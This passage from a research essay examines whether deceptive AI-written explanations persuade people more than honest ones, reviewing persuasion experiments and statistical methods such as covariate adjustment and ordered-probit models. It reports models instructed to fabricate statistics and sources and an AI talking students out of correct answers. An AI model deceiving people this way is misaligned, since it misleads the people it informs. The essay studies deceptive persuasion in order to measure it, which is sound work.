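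These experiments included only 251 students in total, too few to rule out a modest difference. In the combined results, the estimated odds of success for honest advice were about 0.7 times the odds for deceptive advice (95% interval 0.35 to 1.4; own calculation from the published coefficients).

When students were confident, however, honest arguments succeeded much more often than deceptive ones. In the opening conversation, students were typically more than 90% confident in the answers under discussion, and the AI had no track record yet. Honest arguments succeeded 84% of the time and deceptive ones 57%. Jones and colleagues estimate that the truth's advantage was about 1 point at 50% confidence and 17 points at 90%.

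This is the opposite of a deceptive advantage. It suggests that when deceptive explanations change confident beliefs more in other experiments, they do so because they have more room to move those beliefs. An honest explanation that contradicts an equally confident belief may change it more than a deceptive one would.

But equally confident people may not hold their beliefs equally firmly. Someone who is confidently right about a physics puzzle may have worked out the answer, while someone who is confidently wrong may be relying on an intuition that a good explanation can easily correct. In that case, the honest AI's listeners were easier to persuade. Whether this counts as a confound depends on the question. Good reasons for a true belief ordinarily help people resist deception, but those reasons come from the listener, not the AI's text.

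Another experiment helps to test whether the truth's advantage comes from the arguments or from confidently wrong people giving way more easily. Some students received only a hint that named the AI's answer and gave no reasons. Correct hints were no more persuasive than incorrect ones, but they should have been if confidently wrong people simply gave way more easily. The advantage therefore seems to require an argument, although hints changed so few minds that a difference would have been harder to see.

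### Claims that most people get wrong

If unequal starts explain the deceptive advantage, it should reverse on popular misconceptions.

The conspiracy experiments come close to this test. After the deceptive conversations in the first study, average belief was about 69. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second AI conversation corrected the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending almost 6 points below its original level. Honest arguments had lowered belief by only 12.1 points among people who started at 55.

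Extra room explains only part of the larger fall, which was also larger as a share of room, at 28% compared with 22%, and in log-odds, at 0.81 compared with 0.49 (own calculation from the averages). Another major reason is probably that participants learned the earlier arguments were deceptive. Beliefs formed a few minutes earlier may also be easier to reverse than misconceptions held for years.

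How far an AI moves people's political opinions depends on which side they start on, even when honest and deceptive explanations are not being compared. In the average condition tested by Hackenburg and colleagues, the AI moved people by 9.4 points overall and by 15.2 points if they had initially disagreed with its position. Both figures are measured against a control group, so they do not simply reflect ratings that drift when people are asked again. An AI that mostly addresses people who disagree with it will therefore look much more persuasive than one that mostly addresses people who already agree.

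Testing only misconceptions would give honest explanations more room to move beliefs, just as testing only claims that most people get right gives deceptive ones more room. It is more useful to test both kinds of claim. If deceptive explanations moved beliefs more on the claims people get right, and honest ones moved them more on misconceptions, that would suggest the starting belief causes the difference.

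### Changing only the means

Another approach keeps the claim and the verdict the same and changes only whether the AI may lie.

In April 2024, Anthropic published an early experiment of this kind, *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*. Its Claude models wrote 250-word arguments for 56 opinion statements on subjects such as the regulation of AI companions. In separate prompts, Anthropic instructed the models to make a compelling case, to use expert rhetoric and to use logical reasoning. A fourth prompt allowed them to make up facts, statistics and "credible" sources. Readers rated their support for a statement from 1 to 7 before and after reading an argument. The fourth prompt produced the most persuasive arguments overall.

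But the prompt that permitted lying also emphasized facts, statistics and sources, which the other three prompts did not mention. Anthropic observed that logic and evidence worked better than emotional language, even when the evidence was inaccurate. The extra persuasion might have come from the amount of apparent evidence, and a prompt that asked for real statistics might have worked just as well.

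In the experiment's control condition, readers saw arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water. These arguments could have lowered belief by nearly the whole scale but had almost no effect, so room alone is not enough to make a deceptive explanation persuasive. The result fits curvature, but it may not apply to newer models or less familiar facts. In a later experiment by Jones and colleagues, GPT-4.5 talked students out of correct answers in 42% of conversations, although their average confidence in those answers was 95%.

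Hackenburg and colleagues ran a closer test of dishonest means as part of a larger project covering 76,977 people in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political positions. They told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to persuade people with information in one condition and with fabricated information in another. Persuasion was 0.73 points lower with fabrication, but the difference was not significant (implied 95% interval about −1.7 to 0.3, own calculation from the p-value).

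However, the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The experiment therefore shows that telling this model to fabricate didn't make it more persuasive, but it can't show what effect a large amount of fabrication would have.

Across the whole project, the most persuasive conditions tended to be the least accurate. When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78% to 62%. But the number of inaccurate claims was not linked to persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Each additional claim of any kind was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The most likely interpretation is that models persuade by producing a lot of apparent evidence, and make more errors as they produce more of it.

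*Just the Facts* (2026) examined the same question using honest arguments. In every condition, the AI argued against conspiracy theories. Belief in them fell by only 3.8 points when the AI could not use evidence or reasoned counterargument, compared with 9.1 points when it used evidence and participants knew that it would try to persuade them. Evidence, or what looks like evidence, seems to account for most of the persuasive effect of honest arguments too.

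This would explain why a ban on false statements weakened the deceptive side so much more in the conspiracy experiments. An AI arguing against a false theory has plenty of accurate material, but one arguing for it soon runs short. Costello and colleagues tested the two sets of instructions in separate studies, so a single experiment with both would give a much firmer answer.

Tests of newer models have mostly addressed other questions. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in experiments with 19,145 people. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. The topics were political issues with no correct verdict, so the ranking doesn't show whether true or false verdicts are easier to argue for.

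### One experiment that combines these designs

A single experiment could combine most of these advantages. It would use about 120 factual claims, half of them true, matched so that a separate group of raters finds the true and false ones equally credible. Several current models would write honest and deceptive explanations for each claim, similar in length and number of factual statements. If a model refused to argue one side of a claim, the researchers would drop its explanations for both sides.

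Each participant would rate ten claims from 0 to 100. Software would pick one claim on which the participant was unsure (40 to 60), leaned towards the truth (70 to 90 for a true claim, 10 to 30 for a false one) or leaned equally far the wrong way. It would then assign the participant to one of the groups below. The slider for the second rating would start blank, unlike the preset one in the MIT study.

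| What participants see | Unsure | Leaning towards the truth | Leaning the wrong way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest explanation, accurate statements only | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| Deceptive explanation, invention allowed | 640 | 640 | 640 |
| Deceptive explanation, accurate statements only | 640 | – | – |
| Correct verdict without reasons | 640 | – | – |
| Wrong verdict without reasons | 640 | – | – |
| No advice, second rating only | 640 | 640 | 640 |

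The group without advice shows how much ratings change on their own. This comparison matters most for people who initially lean one way, because their later ratings tend to move back toward the average even without advice (regression to the mean).

Among unsure people, comparing the deceptive explanation that contains false statements with the one that uses only accurate statements shows how much the false statements add to persuasion. Comparing the accurate but deceptive explanation with the honest one shows the effect of arguing for a false conclusion instead of a true one. The groups that see only a verdict show how much of any difference depends on the reasons given.

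The group size of 640 is based on the MIT headline study, where changes in ratings had a standard deviation of about 0.95 on the five-point scale. A common rule sets the size of each group at 16 × (standard deviation ÷ difference)², which gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. To detect a difference of 0.15 points, each group needs 16 × (0.95 ÷ 0.15)², or about 640 independent responses (own calculation). That difference is about half the smaller advantage in the MIT study and equals just under 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100. The whole experiment would need 7,680 people, about a tenth as many as Hackenburg and colleagues had.

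That is a minimum for two reasons. First, the figure of 0.95 describes absolute changes, and signed changes vary at least as much. Second, the deceptive advantage will differ from claim to claim. If its standard deviation between claims is 0.4 points, no number of participants would be enough to reliably detect an average advantage of 0.15 across claims in general with the 28 headlines of the MIT study. With 120 claims, each of the two groups in the main comparison would need about 1,200 people (own calculation).

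If the deceptive advantage comes only from unequal starting beliefs, deceptive explanations should move people who lean towards the truth as much as honest explanations move people who lean equally far the wrong way. If deceptive explanations are more persuasive in themselves, they should move beliefs more in this comparison too.

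## Adjusting for starting belief after the data are collected

Most published experiments did not equalize starting beliefs, so a fairer comparison using their data has to adjust for the difference in the analysis. Medical statisticians have a standard method for trials in which patients start at different levels, but applying it in the obvious way to honest and deceptive explanations does not change the result.

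### Change scores and covariate adjustment

Vickers and Altman (2001), in *Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements*, compare two ways to analyse a trial that measures patients before and after treatment. A *change-score* analysis subtracts each patient's first score from the second and compares the group averages. *Covariate adjustment*, also called analysis of covariance, predicts the final score from the starting score and the treatment:

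final score = constant + a × starting score + b × group

Group is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, so b estimates how much better treated patients do than untreated ones with the same starting score. A change-score analysis amounts to setting a to 1. In real data, a is usually below 1, because patients who first score far from the average tend to be closer to it the second time.

Their example is a trial of acupuncture in 52 patients with shoulder pain, scored from 0 to 100 with higher scores better. The fitted constant was 24, a was 0.71 and b was 12.7. The equation predicts that a patient who starts at 50 will reach 72.2 with acupuncture and 59.5 with a sham version. By chance, the acupuncture group started with better scores, so comparing change scores understated the benefit, and comparing only final scores would have overstated it.

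When researchers assign treatment at random, change scores and covariate adjustment are both right on average, but covariate adjustment is more precise. If starting and final scores correlate at 0.6, a trial that needs 85 patients to compare final scores needs 68 to compare change scores and 54 with covariate adjustment.

### Lord's paradox

Without random assignment, the two methods can give contradictory answers. The statistician Frederic Lord showed this in 1967 with an invented study of students' weight, which *Lord's 'paradox' explained* (Tennant, Tomova and colleagues, 2023) re-examines. Boys weigh more than girls on average in September, and neither sex's average weight has changed by the following June. One statistician compares the changes and finds no difference between the sexes. Another compares boys and girls who had the same weight in September, finds that the boys are heavier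 in June, and concludes that boys gained more.

Both calculations are correct. If a boy and a girl both weigh 65 kg, he may be light for a boy and she may be heavy for a girl. If each then drifts towards the average for their own sex, he gains weight and she loses it, even though neither group's average changes.

Tennant and colleagues simulated such data with a 12 kg difference between the sexes at both times. They set the direct effect of sex on final weight to 6 kg for students with the same starting weight. Change scores gave an estimate of 0 kg, and covariate adjustment gave 6 kg. But with inaccurate scales, covariate adjustment gave 7.8 kg, and averaging two starting measurements reduced this only to 7.0 kg.

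Covariate adjustment can also produce a difference in change between groups when neither group has changed. *Lord's Paradox in a Continuous Setting and a Regression Artifact in Numerical Cognition Research* simulated two groups of children whose abilities differed but stayed constant between two tests. Random errors in the first test were enough to make the adjusted changes differ between the groups.

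Statisticians still disagree about how to resolve the paradox. According to *Target parameters and bias in non-causal change-score analyses with measurement errors*, the computer scientist Judea Pearl argued that the right method depends on the question. Change scores capture the total effect of belonging to a group, including any effect that comes from its different starting level, while covariate adjustment aims to estimate the direct effect, with the starting level held fixed. Tennant and colleagues reply that both methods can estimate the same effect, and that they give different results because each is biased when its assumptions fail.

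### Balanced beliefs, unequal room

In persuasion experiments, random assignment balances the starting beliefs of people who read honest and deceptive explanations, so it might seem to rule out Lord's paradox.

Suppose 80% of people rate a true claim at 80 out of 100 and the other 20% rate it at 20. The honest and deceptive explanations are equally strong, with a likelihood ratio of 3, and everyone updates by Bayes' theorem. The table shows how far each explanation moves people towards its verdict (own calculation).

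| Readers | Starting belief | Honest: room | Honest: change | Deceptive: room | Deceptive: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed (80%) | 80 | 20 | 12.3 | 80 | 22.9 |
| Misinformed (20%) | 20 | 80 | 22.9 | 20 | 12.3 |
| Everyone | 68 | 32 | 14.4 | 68 | 20.7 |

The deceptive explanation has an advantage of 6.3 points, although the two are equally persuasive. Adding starting belief to the analysis as a covariate does not change the advantage, because both groups of readers started at 68 on average. The covariate also looks irrelevant, with an estimated coefficient of zero, because a higher starting belief goes with less movement after an honest explanation and more after a deceptive one, and these opposite slopes cancel out (own calculation).

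In a regression of the final rating on the starting rating, like the medical equation, b measures how far apart the two explanations leave people's ratings. The explanations move beliefs in opposite directions, so this gap is the sizes of the two changes added together, here 35.2 points. It doesn't show which explanation moved people further.

To compare the size of the changes, researchers have to score each rating by its agreement with the AI's verdict. Average starting agreement is then 68 for honest explanations and 32 for deceptive ones. The groups now start at different levels, as the boys and girls did in Lord's example, and the two methods disagree again. Deception has an advantage of 6.3 points when change scores are used, and none after covariate adjustment for starting agreement (own calculation).

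Room is simply 100 minus starting agreement, so the adjustment needs room as a predictor:

change towards the AI = constant + a × room + b × deceptive + c × room × deceptive

The last term is an *interaction*, which allows the effect of room to differ between honest and deceptive explanations. Scientifically Sound's *Adjusting for differences at baseline in controlled trials* (2016) describes the medical version, which tests whether a treatment works better for patients who start with more pain. If room is measured from the middle of the scale, b is the deceptive advantage when both explanations have 50 points of room. In this example, b and c are both zero, which correctly shows that the explanations are equally persuasive.

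### Equal room, different people

Random assignment made the readers of the two explanations comparable, but grouping them by how much room their beliefs had to move undoes this. With 80 points of room, both explanations move people by 22.9 points, though the people moved by the honest explanation started out misinformed and those moved by the deceptive one started out informed.

Suppose the misinformed people are more stubborn and treat every argument as weaker evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 2. An honest explanation then moves them only 13.3 points, from 20 to 33.3, while a deceptive explanation still moves informed people 22.9 points. Both explanations have 80 points of room, so the stubbornness of the misinformed group makes deception appear to have a 9.5-point advantage. With 20 points of room, honest explanations move beliefs 3.4 points more than deceptive ones, because they now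 have the less stubborn readers (own calculation).

An analyst who saw only these results could easily conclude, wrongly, that deception works best on people with strong opposing beliefs. The opposite mistake is also possible, because an adjusted analysis will make honest explanations look more persuasive than they are if misinformed people hold their beliefs weakly.

An alternative is to compare changes in log-odds without matching on room. In the stubborn example, the average change is 1.02 for both explanations, which correctly shows no advantage. This comparison keeps the randomized groups intact, but it is right only because these imaginary people follow Bayes' theorem. If people instead moved a quarter of the way towards any verdict, someone starting at 80 would move by 0.35 in log-odds after an honest explanation and 0.98 after a deceptive one (own calculation), which would wrongly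 suggest that deception persuades more. The room model would handle those people correctly, but matching on room means comparing different people.

Estimating the effect for people who start at 50 avoids this choice, but the estimate is only trustworthy if enough people start near 50. In the stubborn example nobody does, so the model fits straight lines between people at 20 and people at 80 and gives a false deceptive advantage of 3.1 points at the midpoint (own calculation).

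The same problem arises when nearly everyone gets a claim right. If 95% of people already believe a true claim, only about 15 of 300 people who read an honest explanation of it have much room to move. Tennant and colleagues advise limiting such comparisons to the range of starting beliefs in which both groups have enough people, even though the result then applies only to people in that range.

Repeated ratings can help adjust for stubbornness. In the MIT headline study, each person rated 20 headlines and was probably right about some and wrong about others. A model that estimates each person's typical response to the AI can compare how the same person reacts when they are right and when they are wrong. This removes the effect of general stubbornness, but not of stubbornness that varies by subject.

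### Regression to the mean

A rating depends partly on what someone believes and partly on chance variation in where they put the slider. Some people with very high first ratings set the slider too high by chance, so the group's second ratings tend to be lower even if nothing has persuaded anyone. For the same reason, people with very low first ratings tend to move up. This effect is called *regression to the mean*.

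Regression to the mean does not affect the average of a whole sample if the first and second ratings contain the same kind of random error, because the upward and downward movements cancel out. It appears when researchers select people by their first ratings, as the conspiracy experiments did by including only those between 25 and 75, or group people by those ratings, as adjusting for room to move does.

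Suppose first ratings of a true claim average 68 and have a correlation of 0.9 with second ratings made without any advice. If the spread stays the same, people who first chose 20 will drift up by an average of 4.8 points, and people who first chose 80 will drift down by 1.2. Both groups have 80 points of room to move, the first up after an honest explanation and the second down after a deceptive one. Comparing them wrongly attributes 4.8 points of drift to the honest explanation and 1.2 to the deceptive one, which gives honest explanations a false advantage of 3.6 points (own calculation).

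The false advantage is the same at every level of room. For a true claim with average first rating m and correlation r, it equals (1 − r) × (2m − 100) points (own derivation). It favours honest explanations whenever people lean towards the truth on average, because misinformed people then start further from the average than equally confident informed people. Adjusting for room can therefore overcorrect and hide a real advantage for deceptive explanations.

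Regression to the mean can also make room to move look more important than it is. *The correlation between baseline score and post-intervention score* (Clifton and Clifton, 2019) shows that change scores are always correlated with starting scores, usually negatively. People with more room would therefore tend to move further even if the end of the scale, curvature and agreement had no effect.

Researchers can measure this drift directly by having a group rate each claim twice without advice. They have to compare people with the same first rating, because the group's overall average may not move. If people who start at 20 rise by 25 points after an honest explanation and by 5 points without one, the explanation accounts for 20 of the 25 points.

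The no-advice group also needs to use the same slider. The MIT study preset its slider to each person's first rating, so people who left it alone exactly repeated any random error in that rating. This probably made regression to the mean weaker than it would be with a blank slider, but the study had no group from which to measure how much remained.

### Models for ratings with ends and steps

The methods so far treat ratings as ordinary numbers, so a change from 3 to 4 counts the same as a change from 4 to 5. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* (Liddell and Kruschke, 2018) surveyed three leading psychology journals and found that every article analysing ordered ratings of this kind made that assumption. The paper showed that the assumption can produce effects that do not exist, hide real ones and even reverse which group has the higher average. The same errors affect interactions,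 and averaging several ratings does not remove them.

They recommend an *ordered-probit* model. It assumes that each person has an underlying strength of belief that can take any value, and that thresholds divide this range into the available answers. Someone whose belief passes the highest threshold chooses "definitely true", however far past it the belief is. The model estimates the thresholds from the ratings and compares explanations by how far they shift the underlying beliefs.

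Suppose underlying beliefs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and people report them on a five-point scale with thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. If beliefs start at an average of 1, the average rating is 3.93. An honest explanation that raises every belief by 1 increases the average rating to 4.62, and a deceptive one that lowers every belief by 1 reduces it to 3.00. The average rating therefore changes by 0.69 points for the honest explanation and 0.93 for the deceptive one, although the underlying shifts are equal in size (own calculation). With enough data, an ordered-probit model would recover the equal shifts.

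Bürkner and Vuorre (2019) provide a tutorial for fitting such models in the statistics program R. The MIT slider allowed 41 answers, from 1.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1, so researchers would probably need to merge some answers or use a model for continuous ratings with two end points.

The best method depends on how the ratings arise. Šimkovic and Träuble simulated several kinds of data with ceilings and floors. Converting ratings to log-odds worked well for some continuous data but much less well for ratings in steps, where tests based only on rank order often did better. With standard tests, an interaction sometimes appeared as a simple difference between groups, or the reverse. In the worst cases, a stronger ceiling or floor made the estimate less accurate but its margin of error smaller. Discarding the most extreme values performed worst in their two-group comparisons.

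Šimkovic and Träuble also show how to test whether a ceiling could explain a result. One study found that people judged moral transgressions less harshly after seeing words related to cleanliness. A replication found no such effect, and the original researcher attributed this to a ceiling because ratings were higher in the replication. Šimkovic and Träuble simulated ratings with the original effect and increasingly strong ceilings. With a ceiling as strong as the one in the replication, a model for ordered ratings still detected the effect, so a ceiling was an unlikely explanation.

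The same approach would work for deceptive explanations. Researchers could take participants' first ratings, simulate honest and deceptive explanations of equal strength, and measure the resulting deceptive advantage. If it were about as large as the observed advantage, unequal starting beliefs would be enough to explain the observed one. The result would depend on the assumed rule for how beliefs change, so researchers would need to try several rules.

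No model can recover information that the slider did not record. Šimkovic and Träuble conclude that a good analysis can replace a misleading answer with an uncertain one, but that only a better measure can avoid the uncertainty. An ordered-probit model also relies on assumptions about the underlying scale, and it cannot show whether misinformed people are more stubborn.

### Treating claims as a sample

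A study of 28 headlines gives stronger evidence about those headlines than about news in general. Some of them may suit deceptive explanations unusually well, and thousands of extra ratings of the same headlines would not reveal this. A *mixed model* accounts for this by treating the headlines as a sample from a larger population. It lets starting belief and the advantage of deceptive explanations differ for each headline, then estimates the average advantage and how much it varies between headlines.

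The MIT researchers made a partial correction by clustering their standard errors by participant and by headline, which allows for ratings of the same headline being alike. If all the ratings had been independent, the standard errors would have been less than half the published size, at about 0.04 points instead of 0.10 for false headlines and 0.03 instead of 0.08 for true ones (own calculation).

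Clustered standard errors tend to be too small when there are few clusters, and the study had only 11 false headlines and 17 true ones. After a rough correction that widens the margins to suit samples of that size, the interval for the deceptive advantage runs from 0.07 to 0.51 points on false headlines and from 0.23 to 0.57 on true ones (own calculation). Both intervals are above zero, so the small number of headlines is unlikely to explain the advantage.

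The average advantage of deceptive explanations could still differ greatly from their advantage on any one headline. If differences between headlines produced all of the published error, the advantage would have a standard deviation of about 0.33 points across headlines. Honest explanations would then change beliefs more than deceptive ones on roughly one in five false headlines and one in nine true headlines (own calculation). These are upper estimates, because differences between participants must account for some of the error.

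With only one explanation per verdict, even a mixed model could not show whether a large advantage came from the headline or from one unusually good paragraph. Several explanations per verdict would make it possible to separate the two. The headlines were also not a random sample of the news, since the researchers balanced the final set for truth and logical validity.

The differences between headlines could still help test whether unequal room produced the deceptive advantage. The participants' ratings are public, so anyone could plot each headline's deceptive advantage against the extra room its deceptive explanation had to move beliefs. If unequal room produced the advantage, headlines with equal room should show little or none. With only 28 headlines, any trend would be uncertain, and headlines that people find believable may differ in other ways from those they doubt.
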